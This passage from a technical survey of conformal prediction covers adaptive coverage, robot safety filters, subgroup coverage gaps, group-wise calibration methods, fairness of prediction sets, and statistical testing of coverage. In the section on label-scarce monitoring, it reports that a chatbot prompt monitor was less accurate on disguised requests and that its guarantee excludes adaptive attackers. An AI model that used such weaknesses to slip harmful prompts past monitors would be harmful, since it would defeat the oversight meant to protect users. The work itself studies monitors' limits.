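ACI with shrinking steps satisfies the same requirement but at a worse rate, of order T^((1+β)/2). For β = 0.3 and 250,000 steps, the two rates are 500 and about 3,200, ignoring constants. In simulations of that length, ACI's disagreement with the oracle grew faster for all three values of β tested.

This optimality applies to stable data. After an abrupt change, a threshold based on all past scores adapts slowly, and the method then meets its limit by returning sets that contain everything. The forced empty sets are a more serious problem, since one could occur at a hazardous moment when the ordinary set would have covered the outcome. Gui and colleagues also consider separate limits for too many and too few misses, and find that the looser limit determines the rate. A user could therefore set a tight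 limit on too many misses and a loose one on too few, which would make forced misses rare.

### Robots that adjust their caution

Two 2026 papers use ACI in safety filters, programs that replace a robot's intended action with a more cautious one when they predict danger. Both use a world model, a neural network that predicts a compressed description of what the robot will observe next. A second network gives each description a safety value. A negative value means that, according to the world model, the robot can no longer avoid an accident.

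Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use ACI to decide when a learned safety filter should take over. Their method, ACoFi, predicts the safety value of an action and recomputes it one step later from the new observation. The score is the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic, or zero if it was not. ACI turns past scores into a safety margin, and the filter takes over if the predicted value does not exceed that margin.

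In the long run, the next safety value falls below ACoFi's predicted lower limit on at most a fraction α of steps. In one experiment α was 0.2, so the limit could fail on up to one step in five. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not certify that the backup controller is safe.

The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles. The safety value was too low on an average of 140 of the 1,000 steps in each run with a fixed switching threshold, and on 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter and 5.9 without one. The counts of unsafe steps rely on the learned safety value, so they omit any dangerous state that the network rated as safe.

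That omission can lead to a collision. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because the predicted and recomputed safety values came from the same faulty model and therefore agreed. ACI counts a zero score as a hit, so the update relaxed the margin as the car approached an obstacle, and the car collided with it.

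Cao and Bansal instead use as their score the distance between the predicted description and the one inferred from the next observation. This distance rose sharply in the slippery zone. ACI converts past distances into a radius around the next prediction. The filter finds the lowest safety value within that radius and takes over if that value is too low. A cap on the radius, calibrated on whole recorded runs, keeps the search from reaching meaningless descriptions.

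For a new run exchangeable with the recorded ones, the theorem limits the fraction of steps on which the distance exceeds the radius. With the settings for a real robot arm, this limit is 45% plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps, and it holds with probability 75%. A ten-second run at the arm's 15 steps per second has 150 steps, so the distance could exceed the radius on 56% of them without violating the guarantee.

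The filter performed far better than this bound suggests. The researchers replayed recorded movements in which the arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failed throws as this one. In simulation, one competitor had fewer accidents than this filter when the world model was wrong, but it often stalled before finishing the task.

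Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. It can respond only after the world model makes a visible error, and the first one may come too late to prevent an accident. With their settings, the radius reaches its cap after five misses in a row, which takes a third of a second on the arm. The filter will not detect a danger beyond that cap. Its interventions also produce recovery movements that may be absent from the recorded runs, which would break the exchangeability that the theorem assumes.

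### When most outcomes remain unknown

ACI requires feedback after every step on whether the prediction set missed the outcome. If the code records a hit whenever no outcome arrives, each such step raises the working rate by 0.0005 with the settings above. Starting from 0.1, the rate reaches 1 after 1,800 of these steps, and the prediction sets are then empty.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers an extreme case in which the system never learns whether any of its predictions was right, because at each step it either issues a prediction set or asks for the true label, but not both. A chatbot operator faces this choice if a cheap monitor handles most prompts and passes a few to a human reviewer, who labels only those.

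At each step, the OCPQ method requests the label with probability ε. Otherwise it picks a threshold m between 0 and 1 and returns every label whose estimated probability is within m of the highest. A set that contains the true label earns a reward of 1 − m(1 − β), where the user chooses β between 0 and 1. A miss or a label request earns nothing. Each label OCPQ receives shows what every threshold would have earned on that step. OCPQ scales up these rewards to account for the steps without labels, and it picks thresholds with higher estimated totals more often.

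The coverage guarantee comes from comparing OCPQ with the threshold m = 1, which returns every label and so earns β at each step. The best fixed threshold therefore earns at least βT over T steps, and if OCPQ's total reward is at most N lower, OCPQ earns at least βT − N. Only steps with a hit earn anything, and none earns more than 1, so OCPQ covers the outcome on at least a fraction β − N/T of steps. Skalse and colleagues show that N grows in proportion to T^(2/3) on average if the system requests labels on a fraction T^(−1/3) of steps. The guaranteed coverage is then β minus a term that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), even if every request counts as a miss.

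Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on a model that sorts chatbot prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. The model had trained only on plainly worded prompts. It classified 78.5% of such prompts correctly, but only 59.1% of prompts that disguised the same kinds of request, as people might do to evade a safeguard. OCPQ requested labels for about 5% of prompts, and its coverage stayed above the theoretical minimum in both cases. ACI, which received every label, gave smaller sets at similar coverage, though they found the difference surprisingly small.

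The guaranteed minimum coverage is low for streams of this length. With 32 thresholds and the 8,584 plain prompts, it is 23 points below β, so β = 0.9 guarantees only 67% coverage. With a million prompts, it would be about 5 points below β. The sets can also be too large to act on. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets for the disguised prompts contained three labels on average and covered 72% of the true labels.

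Requesting labels at random also provides little information about rare dangers. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, OCPQ would receive labels for about five of them. The guarantee assumes that the stream of prompts is fixed in advance. The proof covers an attacker who knows the model and the algorithm, but not one who rewrites later prompts after seeing how the monitor handled earlier ones.

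## How an average guarantee can hide a failing subgroup

Even when exchangeability holds, overall coverage of 90% can hide much lower coverage in one group. The smaller the group's share of the population, the lower its coverage can be, and in a small enough group it can be zero.

### How far coverage in one group can fall

If a group makes up a share π of the population and has miss rate m, its misses add πm to the overall miss rate. The overall rate is at most α, so m is at most α/π. When π is no larger than α, this bound is 1 or more, and the method may miss every outcome in the group.

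With α = 0.1, a group that makes up 20% of the population can have a miss rate of 0.1/0.2 = 50%, so its coverage can fall to 50%. This happens when the prediction sets contain the true outcome for everyone outside the group. The ambulance service was in this position before it expanded, when its threshold covered every city call and half of the rural ones. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the ratio is 0.1/0.05 = 2, which is above 1, so coverage can be zero. Coverage among everyone else would then be 90/95, or about 95%.

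| Group's share of the population | Lowest coverage at a nominal 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a 5% average miss rate that is 10% for men and 0% for women. With that average, 10% is the highest rate possible for a group that makes up half the population. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model has memorised 90% of the population and learned nothing that applies to the rest. Its prediction sets contain the outcome for every memorised case and miss it for all the rest, which gives 90% coverage overall.

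The same arithmetic also limits how widespread poor coverage can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that, for any δ between 0 and 1, coverage given the input is at least 1 − α/δ for at least a share 1 − δ of cases. At a nominal level of 90% (α = 0.1), setting δ = 0.2 gives coverage of at least 50% for at least 80% of cases. At δ = 0.1 the bound is zero, so it does not rule out zero coverage for the worst-served 10%.

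Colombo also derives a bound from the variance of coverage across inputs, which can be tighter. If that variance is 0.01 at a nominal level of 95%, coverage is at least 51% for all but 5% of cases. But the variance is hard to measure. Colombo estimated it on four datasets by counting misses among a few cases with similar inputs, and the estimates ranged from 0.007 to 0.015. With five such cases, as on the smallest dataset, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095 even if coverage were 95% everywhere.

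### Why hazardous groups tend to fall short

Ordinary conformal prediction applies one threshold to every group. Let Fₐ(t) be the fraction of group a whose true outcomes have scores of at most t, and let q be the threshold that covers a fraction 1 − α of the whole population. Coverage in group a is then exactly

Fₐ(q).

The group's coverage falls below 1 − α when its own (1 − α) quantile is higher than q, meaning its scores have a heavier upper tail than the population's. The shortfall is the fraction of the group with scores between q and that quantile. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain low coverage in forecasts for Alzheimer's patients, and *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses it to explain low coverage in predictions of road injuries.

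Suppose 5% of an ambulance service's calls come from mountain roads. The forecast errors are normal around zero, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes for mountain calls and 4 minutes for the others. The pooled 90% threshold is 7.1 minutes, which covers 92% of the other calls but only 45% of the mountain calls. To cover 90% of mountain calls, the threshold would have to be 19.7 minutes. Mountain calls are so few that including them raises the pooled threshold only from 6.6 to 7.1 minutes.

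More calibration data do not help. A larger calibration set brings the threshold closer to q, but q is too low for the mountain calls, so their coverage would still be 45% even with a million calibration calls.

Hazardous groups are often hard to predict. Many are rare, so the model has had few examples to learn from, and their outcomes may also vary more. A driver wearing a seat belt usually survives a low-speed crash unhurt, whereas an unbelted driver in a high-speed crash may escape with bruises or die. But a hazardous group's scores don't always have a heavy tail. Rafe and Das point out that, by the formula, a group with a higher quantile has coverage below the nominal level, but that data are needed to identify those groups. A hazardous group with predictable outcomes could have coverage above 90%. The ranking of groups can also change with the nominal level, because two score distributions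 can cross.

The analyst can remove the shortfall by dividing each ambulance error by its group's true standard deviation (12 or 4 minutes). The scores then have the same distribution in both groups, and a threshold of 1.645 covers 90% of each group. In practice the analyst has to estimate these standard deviations, which is hardest for groups with little data.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

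An ideal method would guarantee 90% coverage for each input, such as a patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms. Vovk proved that no method can do this usefully without assumptions about the distribution, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*.

These results apply to inputs that each have probability zero, as any exact value does on a continuous scale. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution. Then, at almost all inputs of this kind, its sets for a numerical outcome have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. In classification, each label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so with five labels and a nominal level of 90%, the sets contain at least 4.5 labels on average. The forecaster from the first section, whose sets contain every outcome or none, would meet the requirement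 if it chose between the two at random.

The proof relies on a change in the population that the data cannot reveal. Here is a version with numbers.

1. Suppose a method claims 90% coverage at every input, but for some inputs it returns an interval shorter than 100 minutes with probability 15%.
2. Among these inputs, choose a set so small that it contains only one case in ten million. A sample of 1,000 cases will almost certainly include none of them.
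3. Imagine a second population that differs from the first only within this small set, where the outcomes are spread evenly over a range of a million minutes. Samples from the two populations almost always look alike, so the method still returns short intervals there about 15% of the time.
4. In the second population, these short intervals almost never contain the outcome. The method therefore misses about 15% of outcomes in the small set, which contradicts its claim of 90% coverage at every input in every population.

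The same argument works for any finite length in place of 100 minutes and any probability above 10%. For a classifier, every case in the small set has the same label in the second population, so the method has to include that label at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to each label.

Rafe and Das note that the problem remains even when there are only a few possible outcomes, because it comes from the inputs. If an exact input value occurs often, the analyst can calibrate on the cases that share it. Recorded ages and speed limits repeat, but a full crash record with dozens of fields may be unique.

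The theorem rules out a useful guarantee that holds for every possible population. It does not show that coverage is poor at most inputs in any real population. Lei and Wasserman construct a method whose coverage approaches the nominal level at each input as the sample grows, if the distribution is smooth enough. Nobody can verify that assumption from a finite sample, and it has the least support where data are sparse.

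### Requiring coverage in every large group

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee would be achievable. This guarantee requires coverage of 1 − α in every group that can be defined from the inputs and makes up at least a share δ of the population.

A simple way to do this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below αδ. By the α/π argument, the miss rate in every group with a share of at least δ is then at most αδ/δ = α. For example, a nominal level of 99.5% guarantees at least 90% coverage in every group with a share of at least 5%. If the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, the interval then extends 2.81 standard deviations on either side of the prediction instead of 1.645, so it is 71% wider.

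Barber and colleagues proved that, with continuous inputs, no distribution-free method can do essentially better. Their lower bound on average length also covers methods that sometimes return an empty set, but in this normal example returning empty sets does not reduce the average length. The intervals must be 71% wider even though no group has larger errors than any other, because the method must also work for populations in which one does.

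The requirement is so strict because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think to define. With continuous inputs, no two cases in a sample have the same input, so some set of inputs picks out exactly the cases whose outcomes were extreme. Barber and colleagues use this fact to show that a guarantee for every input group of share δ also holds for groups defined by input and outcome together. One such group is the 5% of cases with the most extreme outcomes for their inputs. To contain 90% of those outcomes, the intervals can miss only 0.5% of all cases, so they need the same 99.5% coverage as before.

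An analyst can obtain useful guarantees by restricting the groups. Lei and Wasserman observe that a group with positive probability supplies repeated cases, unlike a single point on a continuous scale. The analyst can fix a few groups in advance and calibrate each on its own members. If a group has very few calibration cases, however, every finite threshold gives coverage below the target. With n cases, setting the threshold at the kth smallest score gives coverage of only k/(n + 1).

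The collection of groups can even be infinite if it is not too flexible. Barber and colleagues measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. The groups formed by applying a cut-off to a weighted sum of d input variables have dimension d + 1. If this dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases, a method that guarantees coverage in every such group for all exchangeable data again has to return intervals as wide as if the groups were unrestricted. With 300 labelled cases, the threshold is 602, and an embedding of 768 numbers exceeds it with a dimension of 769. When the dimension is well below δn/log²n, their modified split conformal method gives intervals close to the best possible for a method of its kind, but they may be difficult to compute.

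### Groups defined by input and groups defined by outcome

Some subgroups are defined by the input, such as emergency calls from mountain roads. The dispatcher can tell where a call comes from before issuing a prediction, so the system can apply that group's threshold. Other subgroups are defined by the outcome, such as patients who die. The system cannot choose a threshold based on the true outcome, because that is what it has to predict.

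A guarantee for outcome groups is still possible, because conformal prediction tests each candidate outcome separately. Vovk's label-conditional method compares the candidate "fatal" only with calibration cases that were fatal, and the candidate "not fatal" only with those that were not. For a case that turns out to be fatal, the method has compared the true outcome with other fatal cases, so the prediction set includes "fatal" with probability at least 1 − α. A case whose set includes "fatal" is not necessarily likely to be fatal.

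A coverage guarantee for a group, such as motorcyclists, does not ensure the same coverage for an outcome, such as death, and the reverse is also true. Suppose there are 10,000 crashes, 100 of them fatal, and that 500 involve motorcyclists, 40 of whom die. A method that covers 90% of motorcyclists' outcomes can miss 50 of them, and these may include all 40 deaths. A method that covers 90% of fatal outcomes and 90% of non-fatal outcomes can miss 10 deaths and 990 survivals. If the misses include 10 of the motorcyclists who died and all 460 who survived, coverage among motorcyclists is 30/500, or 6%.

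Vovk found a milder contrast in 4,601 emails labelled as spam or legitimate. Over eight random splits at a nominal level of 95%, ordinary conformal prediction missed the true label for 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of legitimate email. Label-conditional calibration brought both rates close to 5%. But when Vovk grouped the messages by input instead of label, the ordinary method made fewer errors on those that looked like spam. It missed the true label for 2.9% of messages with many dollar signs and 6.7% of those with few. The difficult cases were probably spam messages that resembled ordinary email.

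An analyst who wants a coverage guarantee for motorcyclists who die can define a group by both input and outcome. The method then compares the candidate label "fatal" for a new motorcyclist only with past motorcyclists who died. The example has 40 of these, enough for a finite threshold at a nominal level of 95% but not at 99%.

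## Methods that guarantee coverage within chosen groups

An analyst who can say in advance which groups matter can guarantee coverage in each one, provided each has enough calibration cases. If the groups do not overlap, the analyst can simply run split conformal prediction separately in each. Other methods are needed when groups overlap or when some misses do more harm than others.

### Mondrian calibration

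1. Define the groups before looking at the calibration scores, so that every case belongs to exactly one group.
2. Fit the model, and compute the score of every calibration case.
3. In each group, take the k-th smallest of the group's own n scores as its threshold, with k computed from n as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
4. For a new case, find its group and keep every candidate outcome that scores no higher than that group's threshold.

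The rank argument works because a new member of a group is exchangeable with the group's calibration cases. Without ties, coverage in the group is exactly k/(n+1). Only the calibration has to be separate for each group. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) train one model on all groups, which may help a small group. The guarantee is the same as with a separate model for each group.

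The minimum number of calibration cases needed for a finite threshold applies to each group instead of the whole population. That minimum is 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

Some software returns the largest observed score instead of an infinite threshold. Zhong and colleagues did this in their work on Alzheimer's disease because an infinite interval is no use to a clinician. Coverage is then n/(n+1), which is below the nominal level, but a reader cannot tell this from the interval. The table gives the resulting coverage.

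| Calibration cases in the group | Nominal level 90% | Nominal level 95% | Nominal level 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 12 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 40 | 90.2% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| 99 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

With 12 cases, the largest score is the threshold at all three levels, so a user who raises the nominal level from 90% to 99% for safety gets the same intervals.

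A group with only the minimum number of calibration cases has the nominal coverage only on average over calibration sets. With nine independent cases and a nominal level of 90%, true coverage is below 80% for about 13% of calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that this variation is especially harmful in safety-critical uses, where one calibrated model has to perform well. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) recommends about 100 cases per group for a stable threshold.

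That paper also shows how quickly the number of groups can grow. It calibrates separately for every combination of data types a case may have, such as a scan without a blood test. Five data types give 31 combinations, so having 100 cases in each would require 3,100 in total, and more if some combinations are rare. The paper suggests pooling similar combinations when data are scarce. The guarantee then applies to the pool as a whole, and coverage for one combination within it can fall below the nominal level.

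### Calibrating by outcome

Vovk's label-conditional method is Mondrian calibration with outcome classes as the groups. It is useful because ordinary calibration tends to cover the minority class too rarely and the majority class too often, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) notes.

A class with too few calibration cases has an infinite threshold, so its label enters every prediction set. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a remedy that groups classes with similar scores into clusters, each with a shared threshold. Classes too rare to be clustered use the threshold from all the calibration data, as in ordinary calibration.

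Even with plenty of data, detecting a high share of unsafe states can cause many false alarms. Suppose a danger signal is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 in safe states and 2 in unsafe ones. To flag 90% of unsafe states, the system must also flag 24% of safe ones, and to flag 99%, it must flag 63% of safe ones. If 100 of 10,000 states are unsafe, going from 90% to 99% catches nine more of them and adds about 3,900 false alarms.

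*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* calibrates a warning system on unsafe states alone. A person watches simulated flights of a small drone and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at which each of these N flights stopped, and measures the distance from each state to the nearest other stored state. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these distances, with k computed from N in the usual way. During a new flight, the system raises an alert whenever the current state is within this threshold distance of a stored unsafe state.

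Among flights that would become unsafe, the probability of no alert is at most ε, the miss rate the user chose. The method needs no separate calibration data, because the same N states define the danger region and its threshold. With 25 unsafe states, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest performed about as well in the experiments, but it needed 10 of the 25 states for calibration, so the lowest rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%.

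The overall risk of a collision without warning also depends on how often flights hit an obstacle. In one experiment, 52% of the original flights did. Setting ε = 0.2 therefore limits collisions without warning to about 10% of all flights, and none occurred in 50 test flights.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a system that raised an alert at every step would satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, the researchers subtracted the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one. At the same guaranteed miss rate, this gave fewer false alarms than using the distance to the nearest unsafe state alone. The guarantee also counts an alert as successful if it comes only at the moment when the person would have stopped the flight. To get an earlier warning, the person has to stop the flights earlier.

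The "unsafe" group contains different kinds of failure. In simulations with ε = 0.05, the researchers varied how often the drone started on each side of a room, which affected which obstacles it hit. The miss rate stayed near 5% when the stored states included collisions on both sides, even in unequal numbers. When they included collisions on only one side, the miss rate rose significantly as collisions on the other side became more common.

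### Groups that overlap

An injured motorcyclist may also be elderly and have been riding at night on a rural road. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 overlapping groups but 1,024 combinations, most of which would have too few cases for Mondrian calibration.

Barber and colleagues offer a cautious solution, which is to calibrate each group separately and give a new case the union of the prediction sets from all the groups it belongs to. If the data are exchangeable, every group has coverage of at least 1 − α. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), point out that these sets are larger than necessary and that their coverage does not approach the nominal level.

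Gibbs, Cherian and Candès avoid this waste by fitting one threshold that varies with the input. The analyst chooses d functions of the input, such as one per group that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The threshold is a weighted sum of these functions.

1. Take a candidate outcome for the new case, and add its score to the n calibration scores.
2. Find the weights that minimize the total quantile loss over all n + 1 scores.
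3. Include the candidate if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold at the new input.

When the loss is at its minimum, no small change in a group's weight can reduce it, so at most a fraction α of the scores in each group, including the new case's, lie above the threshold. If the data are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the miss rate in every group is at most α, even when groups overlap. Coverage can exceed the nominal level because some scores lie exactly on the threshold, but there are usually no more than d of these.

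For groups that do not overlap, the result is Mondrian calibration. The small-group limit still applies. With eight calibration cases in a group and α = 0.1, the number of misses among the nine cases (the eight plus the new one) can be at most 0.9. It must therefore be zero, so the set must include every candidate outcome.

The functions do not have to represent groups. The guarantee also holds under any covariate shift whose density ratio (the new input density divided by the original) is a weighted sum of the functions, and the analyst does not need to know which of these shifts will occur. The guarantee does not extend to changes in the distribution of outcomes for a given input.

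Multivalid prediction also requires correct coverage among cases that received similar thresholds. This rules out a forecaster whose sets contain either everything or nothing, since its full sets are always right and its empty ones always wrong. Bastani and colleagues credit Jung and colleagues (2021) with first defining multivalidity for prediction intervals. The batch method of Jung and colleagues assumes a fixed sample of independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. It estimates the variance and higher moments of the outcome so that the estimates are correct on average within every group. Intervals based on moments can be wide, because an interval that uses only the mean and variance must extend 3.16 standard deviations either way to cover 90% under any distribution, compared with 1.645 for normal errors.

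Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, MVP, works online and needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction. It does not require exchangeable data or a separate calibration set. It divides the thresholds between 0 and 1 into m ranges and keeps a record for each combination of group and range.

1. When a case arrives, MVP lists all the groups it belongs to.
2. For each range of thresholds, it looks up whether past sets covered too many or too few outcomes in those groups. It combines the groups into one number, giving more influence to large imbalances.
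3. It looks for two neighbouring ranges, one with too much past coverage and one with too little, and picks a threshold on one side of their boundary at random. The probabilities depend on the sizes of the two imbalances.
4. If every range has had too much coverage, it uses the lowest threshold. If every range has had too little, it uses the highest.

The theorem limits the expected difference between actual and nominal coverage, for every group and threshold range at once, even if an adversary chooses each case after seeing the earlier ones. The scores must not be too concentrated at a single value, which the user can ensure by adding a little random noise. The guarantee limits the misses within each group over a long sequence but gives no probability for the next case.

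The permitted difference shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in that group and range. An earlier result had a rate of √T/n for a sequence of T steps, which is much worse for rare groups. If a group appears 1,000 times in a million steps, 1/√n gives about 3 percentage points and √T/n gives about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the constants are large. With ten groups and ten ranges, the explicit limit still allows a difference of more than 50 points after a million steps in one group and range. The practical case for MVP therefore depends on experiments. Bastani and colleagues report that it matched earlier methods under those methods' own assumptions and did substantially better under unexpected shifts or when they measured coverage by group.

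All these methods require groups that can be recognised from the input. In the earlier example, a system missed every outcome at 100 hazardous moments. MVP could correct this pattern if those moments were identifiable beforehand, but only after learning from some of the misses.

### Limiting an expected loss

Instead of counting every miss equally, conformal risk control uses a loss that the user defines, such as 1 if a crash is fatal and the prediction set omits "fatal", and 0 otherwise. A setting λ controls the size of the sets, and the loss must never increase when the sets grow. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, state the rule. If R(λ) is the average loss on n calibration cases and B is the largest possible loss, choose the smallest λ for which

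n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For exchangeable data, the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The left side is the average loss over all n + 1 cases if the new case has the worst possible loss, so the rule never chooses smaller sets than it would using the new case's actual loss. Sets chosen using the actual loss would have an average loss of at most α over the n + 1 cases, and exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss equal to the expected average. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is ordinary conformal prediction.

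When the harmful outcome is rare, α must be small. If 1% of crashes are fatal, a system that never predicts death has an expected loss of 0.01, so setting α = 0.01 guarantees nothing. Limiting omissions to 10% of deaths requires α = 0.001, and the rule then needs at least 999 calibration cases. These would include about ten deaths, close to the nine that label-conditional calibration needs for the same limit.

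Weighting worse harms more heavily does not solve this problem, because the guarantee still limits an average. Suppose missing a death counts 100, any other miss counts 1, and the limit is an average of 0.5 per crash. Over 10,000 crashes with 100 deaths, the expected total may reach 5,000, which allows the system to miss 50 deaths. A limit of 0.1 reduces this to ten deaths, but all ten could be motorcyclists. Setting a limit for motorcyclists requires calibrating separately on their crashes or using one of the methods for overlapping groups.

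The monotonicity condition also prevents a user from adding a penalty for false alarms to the loss, because false alarms become more common as the sets grow. The rule selects the smallest sets that meet the limit on omissions, and the user has to accept however many false alarms those sets produce.

Farinhas and colleagues extend the method to data that are not exchangeable by giving each calibration case a fixed weight. The expected loss is then at most α plus the product of the loss's range and the swap bound on lost coverage. If serious harms carry large losses, even a small departure from exchangeability can therefore loosen the bound considerably. For example, if an omitted death counts as a loss of 100, a change that could lower coverage by at most one percentage point could add 1 to the expected loss, ten times the limit of 0.1.

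A test of the extension used simulated cases with up to ten labels each. The loss was the share of true labels omitted, and the limit on the average loss was 0.2. After abrupt changes in the data, the average loss was 0.246 with equal weights and 0.196 with weights that shrank by 1% for each step back in time. Under gradual drift, the average losses were 0.225 and 0.182, respectively.

### The dispute over equal coverage

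Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage across protected groups, such as groups defined by race or sex, as a form of equal treatment. They argued that a wide interval shows how uncertain the predictions are for a group, and should prompt decision-makers to collect more data.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether people make fairer decisions with such sets. They recruited 600 participants online and gave each 50 test questions on one of three tasks. Participants identified a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, an occupation from a short biography, or an emotion from a voice recording. Some had no help, and others saw prediction sets with a nominal level of 90%, produced by ordinary calibration, Mondrian calibration or a non-conformal method.

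For each group of people in the data, the researchers estimated how much the sets raised participants' odds of a correct answer compared with no help. The last two columns show how much larger this improvement was for the group that gained most than for the one that gained least.

| Task and groups | Largest difference in average set size, ordinary | Same, Mondrian | Inequality of benefit, ordinary | Same, Mondrian |
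|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph, by age | 0.75 labels | 3.16 labels | 26% | 51% |
| Occupation from biography, by gender | 0.03 labels | 0.43 labels | 12% | 33% |
| Emotion from voice, by gender | 0.07 labels | 0.71 labels | 1% | 28% |

Mondrian calibration nearly equalised coverage in all three tasks but made the benefits less equal. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model is less accurate for some groups, which therefore need larger sets to reach 90% coverage, and larger sets help people less. For photographs of older people, ordinary sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 8% and Mondrian sets lowered them by 9%, although neither change was statistically significant. The researchers recommend equalising set sizes instead.

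In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained the same ordering on these tasks with language models in place of people, but the effects differed in size. In the voice task, the inequality under Mondrian calibration was 79% with a language model and 28% with people. Across five calibration methods and four datasets, benefits tended to be more equal when set sizes differed less, but less equal when coverage differed less. The study shares authors with the original experiment, so it is not an independent replication. Liu and colleagues suggest clustering outcome classes of similar difficulty, which reduced differences in set size without using the protected attribute.

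Equal set sizes can leave a hazardous subgroup badly covered. The ambulance service's single threshold gave every call an interval of the same width, but those intervals contained the actual arrival time for only 45% of mountain calls. Wider intervals would be less precise, but dispatchers who rely on the narrow ones will be wrong about most of those calls.

Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' experiments had to choose one label, and every wrong answer counted the same. Someone in that position may do better with a short list that sometimes omits the correct label. However, a robot that avoids every position in a pedestrian's prediction set does not choose among them, and an omitted position may lead to a collision. The experiments did not test this kind of use, or numerical predictions.

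Equal coverage can also mean different things. According to *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023), equal coverage between groups is generally incompatible with equal coverage between members of those groups who have the same outcome. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the experiments as a reason to seek fairness for individuals instead, and adjusts the scores to be symmetric across the possible values of a protected attribute.

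Average set sizes can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men in a dataset have occupations that are easy to predict. Women's sets average two labels in easy occupations and six in hard ones, while men's average 1.5 and five. Women's sets are then smaller overall (2.8 labels against 4.3), although they are larger in both kinds of occupation. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) detects such reversals by reweighting the groups to make their members more comparable.

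Gao and colleagues also modify Mondrian calibration to reduce coverage differences between groups within finer categories. If women have lower coverage than men in one occupation, the method lowers women's scores there and raises men's, while keeping the coverage guarantee for each gender. If women's overall coverage is exactly 90%, any gain in one occupation requires lower coverage in another.

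## Testing and monitoring coverage in use

Every guarantee described so far depends on assumptions that can fail without warning, so users have to measure coverage on labelled cases after deployment. Hazardous cases are usually scarce, and low coverage among a few of them may be due to chance.

### Telling a gap from noise

Suppose a system with a nominal level of 90% covered 33 of 40 hazardous cases, or 82.5%. The 95% Wilson interval contains every true coverage p for which 82.5% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

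|0.825 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/40).

Solving for p gives an interval from 68% to 91%, which includes 90%, so the shortfall could be chance. If true coverage were 90%, seven or more misses in 40 cases would occur about 10% of the time. But the interval also includes 70%, so the result is no evidence that the group is safe. If the system had covered 66 of 80 cases, the same percentage, the interval would be 73% to 89%, which excludes 90%. A tester needs about 90 hazardous cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall when true coverage is 80%.

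If the interval for coverage excludes 90%, the population may have changed, or the calibration set may have been unrepresentative by chance, which can happen even with exchangeable data. The interval alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The Wilson calculation also treats the cases as independent. Suppose the 40 cases are four predictions for each of ten patients, and the correlation between two misses in the same patient is 0.5. By Leslie Kish's standard formula for clustered samples, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 40 predictions give as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval then runs from 58% to 94%. A tester who does not know the correlation can keep one random prediction per patient, but that leaves only ten cases.

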